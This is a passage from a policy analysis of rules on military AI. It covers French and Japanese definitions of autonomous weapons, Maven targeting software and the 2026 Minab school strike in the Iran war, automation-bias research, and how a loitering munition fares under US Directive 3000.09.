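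At the review conference in November, opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This split NATO, since Belgium was one of seven countries leading the push for a treaty. The expert group will instead draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The convention is therefore unlikely to create any new legal duty on testing or human control before 2029.

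Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms at the conference. However, it had not signed the voluntary statement in A Coruña nine months earlier, which weakens the case for voluntary norms as an alternative to a treaty.

### What a promise without a penalty can change

Non-binding texts probably still matter. Forces that fight together need to know how far they can trust each other's software, which gives them a reason to test it in similar ways. A ministry can copy a principle into a contract, where it binds the supplier. And when a government makes a public promise, its parliament, allies and critics can criticize it for breaking that promise.

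In one documented case, the Pentagon turned its 2020 AI principles into requirements in its 2023 weapons directive. But those principles were its own, and it had officials who could refuse to approve weapons. Nobody at NATO can refuse a member's weapon, so this case is weak evidence that promises to allies also become requirements.

*Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank the International Centre for Defence and Security, explains that Europeans had assumed American policy would stay within the shared principles and that weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with them. It argues that the second Trump administration, in order to compete with China, has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy.

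That claim may be slightly too strong, because the president's June memorandum still requires AI to be reliable and controllable, which overlaps with NATO's principles. The bigger change is in how much delay the Pentagon will accept for testing, and NATO's principles set no minimum level of testing. A European army that wants more evidence about an American weapon would therefore do better to demand the test results in the purchase contract than to cite the principles.

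## France and Japan on fully autonomous lethal weapons

France and Japan both endorsed the 2023 declaration on military AI, and each has made a firmer promise of its own. France has renounced lethal autonomous weapons. Florence Parly, then its armed forces minister, promised in April 2019 that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". Japan has said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

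Neither France's nor Japan's promise on fully autonomous lethal weapons rules out drones that choose their own targets, because both governments define such weapons very narrowly.

### What France has renounced

In January 2020 Parly asked the Defence Ethics Committee, which reports directly to the minister, for its view of these weapons. The committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) defines a lethal autonomous weapon by two abilities, both of which it must have. It can change "its own rules of operation", particularly for attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use, and it can decide to act "without any assessment of the situation by human military command".

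The framework of use is the set of limits that commanders place on a mission, such as the target, area, time and rules of engagement. Suppose a commander sends a drone into a valley for two hours to destroy tanks. The drone would be following its rules if it only chose which tanks to hit, but it would be able to change them if it could decide by itself to continue into the next valley or to attack lorries as well.

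France had taken a similar position in UN talks in August 2019, when it described these weapons as capable of "defining or altering the framework of their mission, without human validation". The committee notes that the weapons France has renounced "do not yet exist", and that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed it to do so.

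In July 2020 two French members of parliament, Gouttefarde and Ganay, defined lethal autonomous weapons more broadly, as those that can choose and engage a target by themselves in a changing environment. The committee quoted this definition but preferred its own. One of its members explained in War on the Rocks that the term should mean fully autonomous weapons, which the committee considers ethically unacceptable.

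The opinion is advisory, and the ministry promised only to study it. However, ActuIA reported that the ministry's response condemned any desire to develop, use or export weapons that can change their rules for lethal force beyond the original framework. The official refusal therefore depends on much the same narrow test as the opinion.

### What France allows

The committee calls the acceptable kind a "partially autonomous lethal weapon system". Commanders can let such a weapon identify, classify and attack targets, provided they have assessed the situation and set limits on time and space. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders neglecting their duty to assess and report on the situation.

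The committee wrote 25 guidelines, and several would restrict a weapon considerably:

- The weapon should never be able to leave its framework without intervention by the chain of command.
- Only the chain of command may change the targets during a mission or cancel it.
- In an emergency, the chain of command must explicitly approve any new framework.
- One weapon should not be able to give another a mission outside the original framework without prior approval.
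- Critical functions need a defined qualification process, which should make it possible to investigate incidents.
- People must keep control, with "emergency deactivation systems if necessary".

France also reviews the legality of a weapon during preparation, production and use, and the committee wants a complete review whenever a lethal weapon gains autonomy in making decisions. The committee sets no minimum reliability, but it recommends especially thorough qualification for AI functions that have a large impact and little supervision.

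The boundary between the two categories is less clear than the definitions suggest. The committee accepts that a partially autonomous weapon may carry machine-learning software that can change its own rules during a mission, although this ability is supposed to distinguish the forbidden category. Presumably the permitted weapon may change its rules only within its framework. But the committee can't rule out "exceptional cases" in which commanders would accept a weapon overriding its specifications for the military advantage. It concludes that the boundary must depend on technical and organisational safeguards, not only on people using the weapon properly.

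The two categories also leave a gap. A drone with fixed rules, no time limit and no safeguards isn't fully autonomous, because it can't change its rules, but it doesn't qualify as partially autonomous either. The committee would surely reject such a drone, but France's formal refusal doesn't cover it.

The committee's later opinion on military AI in general, *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, calls for systems to be tested, verified and validated for defined uses. It also recommends that commanders and their delegates be able, where appropriate, to vary how automated certain functions are. The same drone could then need an operator's approval to attack each tank in the morning and attack without approval in the afternoon. This flexibility would be useful if an enemy jammed the radio link, but it would also let commanders or their delegates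 turn off the requirement for human approval. The opinion also describes a January 2024 ministerial instruction setting out France's military AI strategy, which aims to speed up the use of AI.

### Japan's three steps

Japan has written its refusal to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons into a procedure. On 6 June 2025 its defence minister announced a guideline for developing equipment that uses machine learning (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). The guideline, *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), covers projects from the first concept to the end of research and development, mainly those that build prototypes.

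The first step is to sort projects by risk. A project is low-risk if the AI's output doesn't affect any function with destructive capability. A supply robot that uses AI to navigate would normally qualify. The office running a low-risk project assesses the risks itself. If the output does affect a destructive function, the project goes to a legal and policy review. The guideline doesn't specify who sorts the projects, which is a significant omission because a low-risk label removes the need for both reviews.

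The legal and policy review takes place before the project starts. The project office answers questions from a panel that makes overall decisions about AI equipment. The panel's reviewers, who must include legal experts and the responsible departments, check two requirements.

Requirement A-1 concerns the law. The reviewers ask, among other things, whether the design concept distinguishes military targets from civilians and includes measures to prevent attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The official English translation excludes a project that is "non-compliant" with the law. The Japanese original, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*, is stricter and excludes a project if the ministry cannot ensure compliance. For example, the ministry might have no evidence that a drone would attack ambulances but still be unable to ensure that it wouldn't.

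Requirement A-2 excludes any autonomous lethal weapon that "operates completely without human involvement". The explanation describes this as a weapon that lacks an appropriate level of human judgment and that people can't operate within a responsible chain of command. Read literally, this excludes only weapons that fail on both points. The checklist is stricter, since reviewers check whether the concept provides for both appropriate human judgment and operation within a responsible chain of command. The ministry calls A-2 its current policy position and may revise it as international discussions develop.

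The ministry cancels any project that fails this review, which is a clearer consequence than any in the Australian or Canadian policies. A project that passes becomes "high-risk" and moves to the technical review, which has seven requirements.

| Requirement | A question for the project office |
|---|---|
| B-1 Human responsibility | Can the operator intervene and control the system at the right time and to the right degree? |
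| B-2 Operator understanding | What prevents operators from relying on the AI too much? |
| B-3 Fairness | Does bias in the model stay within an acceptable level? |
| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | Can someone later check the data, methods and algorithms? |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | Do the tests use a variety of measures? |
| B-6 Safety | Is there a mechanism to reduce the risk of serious failure? |
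| B-7 Legal compliance | What prevents use that breaks the law or internal rules? |

Ministry staff with expertise in AI conduct this review at milestones including before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operational use. They consult outside experts when necessary. The guideline doesn't specify what happens to a project that fails. The reviewers could presumably send it back for changes, but nothing in the text prevents a weapon with an unresolved technical problem from moving to the next stage.

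The requirements also contain no minimum scores. For B-5, the project office must show only that it has considered using data that simulates operational conditions, not that it has used it. An appendix lists suggested tools from the US defence department, including a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system and a check for whether a model's predictions depend on attributes such as gender and race. Neither would help much to reveal that a vehicle recogniser fails in snow, but the appendix also lists a tool that could, by comparing a model's performance on different parts of the data.

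### Which projects have gone through the reviews

The ministry doesn't appear to have publicly named any project that has passed or failed a review. Its English summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), gives four examples of AI development: an uncrewed combat support vessel, a long-endurance underwater vehicle, a system of ground robots, and AI for drones. It doesn't claim that they passed a review. The underwater project was due to end in fiscal 2024, before the guideline existed. For projects already under way in June 2025, the ministry decides case by case how to apply the guideline.

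Newer projects would be a better test. The ministry's evaluation of planned research, *令和７年度政策評価書* (2025), published in August 2025, includes drones that work with Japan's next fighter and an AI-driven ground vehicle that works with drones. Any such project that will build a prototype whose AI affects a weapon should have a legal and policy review before it starts. But the guideline doesn't require the ministry to publish the result, so a project could be cancelled without outsiders learning why.

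The guideline also doesn't cover equipment that Japan buys ready-made. In May 2026 the ministry announced in *新たな重要装備品等の選定結果について* (2026) that it had chosen a small attack drone to search for and identify vehicles from the air and engage targets quickly. It selected the model through competitive bidding and had already budgeted for mass-produced drones. The notice doesn't specify whether a person selects each target or whether the drone uses machine learning. If the drone uses machine learning to select targets, it is the sort of weapon that the two reviews should examine, but Japan could buy it without either. Japan would still have to review its legality under Article 36.

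### A drone that picks its own tanks

Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy tanks of one model inside a marked valley during the next two hours. The drone has no radio link after launch. It uses the vehicle recogniser to search the valley, picks individual tanks and attacks them without anyone seeing or approving its choices. The tanks have crews, so the weapon is lethal.

| Source of the definition | What makes a weapon autonomous, or fully autonomous | Result for the drone |
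|---|---|---|
| US directive | It selects and engages targets after activation without further operator intervention | Autonomous, so it needs senior reviews unless someone waives them |
| French members of parliament, 2020 | It chooses and engages targets by itself in a changing environment | A lethal autonomous weapon |
| French ethics committee | It can change its rules beyond the framework and act without an assessment by command | Partially autonomous, so France could use it under conditions |
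| Japanese guideline | It operates completely without human involvement | Probably acceptable, if it passes the reviews |

Under the French committee's definition, the commander's decision before launch counts as the assessment of the situation, and the drone never changes its own rules. France could therefore renounce lethal autonomous weapons and still field this drone. The United States, which has made no such promise, would normally put the same drone through its senior reviews.

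Under the French distinction, the same attack can fall within or outside a drone's framework, depending on its orders. Suppose the drone in the example finds no tanks and attacks a rocket launcher instead. It would have exceeded its framework if its software had added launchers to the target list by itself, but not if the commander had ordered it to attack tanks, "or launchers if there are no tanks". The difference matters for accountability because in the second case a person decided that launchers were acceptable targets. However, a commander could write an order so broad that the drone would almost never have to exceed it. The committee requires limits but doesn't specify how tight they must be.

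The French test also doesn't depend on how accurate the drone is. If its recognition software mistakes an ambulance for a tank and the drone attacks, that would be a serious failure of reliability, but it wouldn't make the weapon fully autonomous, because the drone hasn't changed its rules or left the valley.

In Japan, the best argument that the drone meets A-2 is that it doesn't operate "completely" without human involvement, because a person chose the target type, the area and the time. The reviewers would also have to decide whether this was an "appropriate" level of judgment, which the guideline doesn't define. Requirement A-1 could be a more serious obstacle, since the project office would have to explain how a drone that nobody can recall would avoid excessive harm to civilians who entered the valley after launch. B-1 could be too, if the reviewers decided that the right time for an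 operator to intervene was during the attack, though the guideline doesn't require them to decide that.

States have long disagreed about how broad the definition should be. Enemark told a British parliamentary inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the United States and the Red Cross use broad definitions while Britain has used a stricter one, and that disputes over terms have often held up international talks. The description of these weapons in the UN expert group's September 2026 report would probably cover the drone.

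### Why the governments drew the line there

The French committee's best argument is that a weapon which changes its own mission breaks the chain of command and conflicts with the constitutional principle that France's leaders must be free to direct its armed forces. This explains the distinction well, because a drone that chooses among tanks is carrying out an order, while a drone that moves on to another valley has in effect given itself a new order.

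The committee's other arguments give less support for distinguishing fully from partially autonomous weapons. It doubts that fully autonomous weapons could comply with the law, and gives the example of an armed person with an adult's build but childlike features. Even soldiers don't always make the same decision in that situation. The case would be just as hard for a drone with fixed rules, so it is equally a reason to restrict partially autonomous weapons. The committee partly accepts this, since it asks whether a machine can legitimately take over targeting and opening fire at all, but it leaves the answer to a risk analysis for each weapon.

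There are also military reasons for allowing partial autonomy. The committee mentions missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and swarms of small armed drones, which could attack too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle each threat. It also worries about France falling behind less cautious countries. A 2020 report published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, concluded that fully autonomous lethal weapons have no operational value for the armed forces, but that more autonomous weapons would certainly appear soon. France's ban is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because it covers weapons its forces didn't want and still allows the partial autonomy they did want. Banning a weapon before anyone wants it can still be worthwhile.

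Japan's ministry argues that autonomy with human involvement can reduce human error and save labour. Saving labour is especially important to a country with a rapidly shrinking population. The ministry also wants companies to know in advance which projects it will accept.

Critics object that the line is in the wrong place. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) argues that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force, for ethical as well as legal reasons. The German campaign group IMI objected in *Frankreich* (2021) that a person can't competently make the final decision with too much information and too little time. This objection understates how much the French committee allows, because a commander can let the weapon make the final choice of target. The argument for Britain's flexible standard is that careful limits set in advance can be better than a hurried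 approval. That argument would support the committee too, but only if the commander knows who is in the valley and how often the recogniser makes mistakes.

The French research institute FMES (2025) wants the debate to move beyond fully autonomous weapons and consider the roles of people and technology throughout the decision chain. This seems right, because the drone in the valley raises most of the difficult questions even though it doesn't meet the French definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

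### Japan's new vision of 2026

France doesn't appear to have changed its definition in 2026. Japan has put more emphasis on human responsibility while planning to use more AI. In a summary of its first AI policy, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2024) described AI as support for human judgment and promised to ensure human involvement. The ministry's Defence AI Vision, released on 27 November 2026, goes further by stating that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The vision also repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, as 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針* (2026) reports.

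The new wording is stronger on accountability, but it probably doesn't exclude the drone in the valley, because the commander who launched the drone would have ultimate command and could accept responsibility for what it did.

After analysing the conflict with Iran, Japan's defence ministry concluded that the country's forces must keep pace with American decision-making, and planned to reflect this in a revision of its three main security documents by the end of the year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). China's state broadcaster, which is hostile to Japan's military plans, reported in *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (2026) that a draft of one of these documents proposes buying about 52,000 uncrewed systems over five years, including about 10,000 long-range drones for attacking ground targets. If the figures are right, Japan's forces, which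 already struggle to recruit, would find it very hard to assign an operator to every drone, and would have a strong reason to count a commander's choice of area and target type as enough human involvement.

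## Targeting software that advises a human

Decision-support software proposes targets and leaves a person to approve each one, unlike the drone in the valley, which attacks tanks without individual approval. Most rules on autonomous weapons therefore don't apply to such software, even if the person depends almost entirely on its proposals. The US military has relied heavily on decision-support software in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

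### From a picture to an approved target

The main US program of this kind is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that NATO also bought. US forces use it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that during the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Senior officials said it also helped choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

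If the vehicle recogniser were one of its sources of data, the process would look roughly like this:

1. A drone photographs a compound, and the recogniser labels a vehicle there "tank", with a confidence score of 0.94.
2. The software puts the label on a map alongside other data, such as radio intercepts. A language model summarises older reports about the compound.
3. The software proposes the compound as a target, with coordinates, a priority and a suitable weapon.
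4. Analysts check the intelligence and estimate the harm to civilians.
5. A military lawyer advises, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.
6. A crew launches the missile, and afterwards analysts and software assess the damage.

A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the commander in step 5 is usually a three-star officer. The later steps can go quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it.

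Many fixed targets come from a Defense Intelligence Agency database of thousands of possible targets, and an agency is responsible for keeping each entry up to date. AI currently helps more with unknown or moving targets, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Reviewers check a fixed target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a search for changes at the site using image-comparison software.

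A commander at the end of this process can struggle to tell how much evidence there is. Suppose the file on the compound contains the recogniser's label, an analyst's note and a language model's summary, and all three indicate tanks inside. If the analyst wrote the note after seeing the label, and the model summarised the note, the commander has one observation repeated three times.

### Why the weapons directive doesn't cover it

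The software in steps 1 to 3 isn't a weapon, so it isn't subject to Directive 3000.09's senior reviews or to its rules on interfaces and operator training. The missile in step 6 is also exempt from the senior reviews, because an operator has selected its target, which makes it semi-autonomous under the directive.

The directive has no test of how the operator made the selection. A commander who studied the file for a day and one who clicked "approve" after two seconds have both selected the target. Both must use "appropriate care" in authorizing the missile, but the directive doesn't define that phrase. If engineers removed the approval step and connected the software directly to the missile, the result would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need both senior reviews. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep a person in the process, but the directive gives them no reason to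 allow that person enough time to study the file.

The law of war still binds the people who plan and approve the attack, whatever software they use. The Pentagon's AI test manual covers decision support but excludes generative AI, and Maven has used Anthropic's language model, Claude. Testers could therefore have detailed rules for the software that recognises a tank but none for the model that summarises the intelligence about it. Because of a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon planned to move its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

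### Maven in the Iran campaign

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, and about 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Planners had chosen many of the sites long before, so the time to check each one wasn't limited to 86 seconds. But three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have had an updated check, given the speed and size of the campaign.

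Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. That speed affects how much of a safeguard the human decision is. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares a 20-person team using Maven with about 2,000 people in 2003. A smaller team has fewer people who might happen to notice a school, even if most of the 2,000 were presumably not looking for one.

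Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

### The strike on the Minab school

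On the first morning of the war, explosions destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given death tolls of up to 175.

The US government has published no findings. In March, officials told reporters anonymously that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, probably because of outdated targeting data, and The New York Times (2026) reported that this matched satellite images and verified videos. President Trump said in late June that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." According to KEYT, lawmakers say the officer in charge of the inquiry submitted a first version in April and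 Central Command has kept it since. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Defence Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report. He still hadn't released it by 26 November. By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

According to press reports, the school building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a wall had separated the two since about 2015, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but used a tool with no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the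 building several times afterwards without updating the entry. A US official told Associated Press that the people who developed the targets didn't know the building was a school.

The Pentagon also keeps a "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date and that work on it stopped when Hegseth cut the office.

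Accounts differ on whether AI played any part. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, alleges that old information led Maven to target the school. Quoted in Small Wars Journal, he blames both the people who didn't update the database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Military Times reported that House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had picked the building. But former military officials told Albergotti that human analysts were at fault, and the officials who spoke to The New York Times also pointed to human error. Central Command declined to comment on AI while the investigation continued.

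No public evidence shows that AI selected the school. A former senior defence official would be surprised if the school hadn't already been on a target list, since the United States has planned for a war with Iran for decades. Maven may still have ranked the old entry or passed on its coordinates, but only the unpublished report or the system's logs could show whether it did. The public evidence does show that human approval didn't prevent the strike. Somebody had approved the building as a target, apparently using a file about seven years out of date.

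The law of war requires all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using old intelligence shows a failure to take them. The duty is the same whether software or a person proposed the target.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests a short introductory course on AI could make an operator's judgment worse, though the participants were members of the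 public with nothing at stake.

Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of the pictures without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot gave them random advice. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The experiment measures how readily people give way, but it can't show how many mistakes they would make with Maven, because a real system would be much more accurate than this robot.

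Experts are less prone to automation bias, but they still show it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

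None of these experiments used trained targeting staff, who work with lawyers, intelligence files and a chain of command. Still, officers with seconds to decide probably would not resist bad advice better than radiologists do. If software proposed 1,000 targets and 20 were wrong, approvers who caught mistakes as often as the most experienced radiologists would approve about 11 of the wrong ones. Approvers who caught them only as often as the inexperienced radiologists would approve 16.

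Holbrook's participants made their own judgment before seeing the robot's, and most of them still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. An approver who judges first, as is commonly suggested, probably also needs separate evidence, such as a recent photograph, and enough time to look at it.

The most notorious wartime example is disputed. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that staff approved recommendations from Lavender, a system used in Gaza, after about 20 seconds. According to The Cove, the Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that the magazine's figures were baseless.

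### Whether the software reduces mistakes

People also choose wrong targets without any software. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which he commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same position. He authorized fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the data might have changed the outcome.

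The same argument applies to Minab. Albergotti suggests that an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school, and software can do both for every target on a list. Palantir already has a tool that searches news reports, videos and social media for signs of civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* However, much of the case for the tool comes from Palantir's own engineers. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them.

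Research on other tasks partly supports this reply. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were largest in tasks that involved making a decision. Software can therefore improve an analyst's work, but adding a human approver to good software doesn't automatically make the result safer.

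Targeting software can lower the error rate and still increase the number of mistakes, because staff may approve more targets with it. Without the software, a staff might approve 100 targets in a week and get 4 per cent wrong, which is four bad strikes. With it, the same staff might approve 1,000 and get 1 per cent wrong, which is ten. Defenders of the software could correctly cite the lower rate, and critics the six extra bad strikes. Which figure matters more depends on whether the additional strikes were worth making.

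A trial could settle the part of the dispute about error rates. Testers would take old target files whose true contents are now known, including some for schools and clinics with outdated entries, and assign them at random to trained staff with and without the software. Both groups would work at wartime speed. If the true error rates were 4 and 1 per cent, the trial would need about 420 files in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It should also record how many legitimate targets each group rejected, because a group could avoid errors on schools and clinics by rejecting every target.

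A trial can't show how many errors happen in a war, so somebody would also have to investigate strikes afterwards. Lewis considers this check more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. CSET recommends data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, and these teams could do some of this work. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published results from trials or strike investigations for Maven.

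### The September hearing and the new doctrine

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene. Their concern extended beyond weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The experiments on automation bias make this worry plausible, but they don't show how much time a person needs to intervene.

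In April, the Pentagon had already approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to a June Bloomberg report cited in Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The new version has not been released, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post from the software company SoftwareSeni, claims that the commander's job changes from approving each attack to supervising attacks that AI initiates, with the power to veto them. That would be a drastic change, and the post is weak evidence for it because it relies on a news report.

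In a sign of greater caution, the U.S. Air Force has updated its targeting doctrine to match joint doctrine and added requirements on civilian harm, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

The new text's treatment of "target vetting", a check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, could matter more than its passages on AI. Vetting was optional under the doctrine in force when the war began, and it is unclear whether the April revision made it compulsory. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the targets in Iran.

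### What the texts ask of the approver

Most of the allied texts cover targeting software in some way, but they ask little of the person who approves its proposals.

| Text | Does it cover targeting software? | What it asks of the approver |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive | No, only the weapon that carries out the strike | "Appropriate care" in authorizing the weapon |
| US AI test manual | Yes, except generative and reward-trained models | Nothing, though testers check whether users can spot unexpected behaviour |
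| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes, with nearly all other defence AI | A subject expert "should" check output behind important decisions |
| Australia's 2026 policy | Yes | Nothing specific to approving a strike |
| Canada's 2024 strategy | Yes, if the use involves lethal force | To be "in the loop" |
| NATO's principles | Yes | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Japan's 2025 guideline | Probably, if it is part of equipment under development | To be able to intervene at the right time |

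Canada's rule seems strict for autonomous weapons, but decision-support systems satisfy it very easily because they have a person in the loop by definition. None of the texts sets a minimum time for a decision, limits how many targets one officer may approve in an hour, or requires evidence from outside the system.

The Cove's draft script for legal officers does include that last point. It has the lawyer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. But at Minab the independent evidence was the outdated database entry, so the lawyer would also have to ask how old the evidence was.

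In the United States, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Depending on how the Pentagon wrote the new text, Maven might need a senior review. The reviewers would then have to decide what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means for an officer with a list of 1,000 targets.

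## One weapon taken through each set of rules

The rules are easier to compare when applied to a single weapon. Suppose an army buys a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator marks a 5 by 4 kilometre box on a map, sets a 40-minute limit and selects "armoured vehicles" as the target class. The munition searches the box, and its machine-learning recogniser picks the vehicle to hit. The operator can call off an attack by radio, but if jamming cuts the link, the munition continues without the operator. After the weapon enters service, engineers retrain the recogniser on new pictures every month and install the new version.

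Real weapons come close to this. Tan mentions the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. CSIS doubts that anyone has fielded a drone that can do the whole job by itself, though it considers the V2U the closest. Armies want one because a strike by a single piloted drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS's figures for Ukraine.

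### When an operator has selected a "specific target group"

In the United States, the munition would count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior reviews if the operator is judged to have selected a "specific target group". Otherwise it would count as autonomous and need the reviews, because none of the exemptions covers a lethal weapon that searches for tanks to attack.

The glossary in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes a general class of targets from that term. Tan infers from the directive's examples that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad, but the glossary already rules it out.

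The army's lawyers could still argue that the operator chose something narrower than a class, namely the armoured vehicles in one box during 40 minutes. This argument is weak because the directive defines target selection as the identification of a target or a specific group, and an operator who doesn't know whether the box contains any tanks hasn't identified either. It is much stronger if the operator has just watched ten tanks drive into a wood and draws the box around it. Those tanks are a particular formation, and a semi-autonomous weapon may choose among them.

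Tan describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so each tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. An armoured vehicle that the swarm finds there may belong to another unit or another army.

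The directive's provision for "fire and forget" missiles doesn't resolve this. It suits a missile that searches once, when only the selected targets are likely to be in view, but a loitering munition keeps searching for 40 minutes while other vehicles drive into the search area.

The army also has some choice over how the weapon is classified, because a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously. The army could buy the munition for use only against formations that an operator has seen. Commanders would then need specific approval to use it against a whole class of targets, even though its software could already do so. According to Tan, the American company Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones could apparently carry out a whole mission on their own, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

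There is a strong incentive to take this route. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the senior review under the 2012 directive. CSIS took this as evidence of how demanding the review was, but we would also expect it if the services were designing their weapons to avoid the review.

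### What each country would require

The table assumes the United States treats the munition as autonomous. "Binding" means a text makes something compulsory for an identifiable state, ministry or official, even if nobody checks compliance. This is a less demanding test than the five questions for a binding requirement. "Advisory" covers aims and recommendations. "Not found" means no public rule is apparent, though an internal one may exist.

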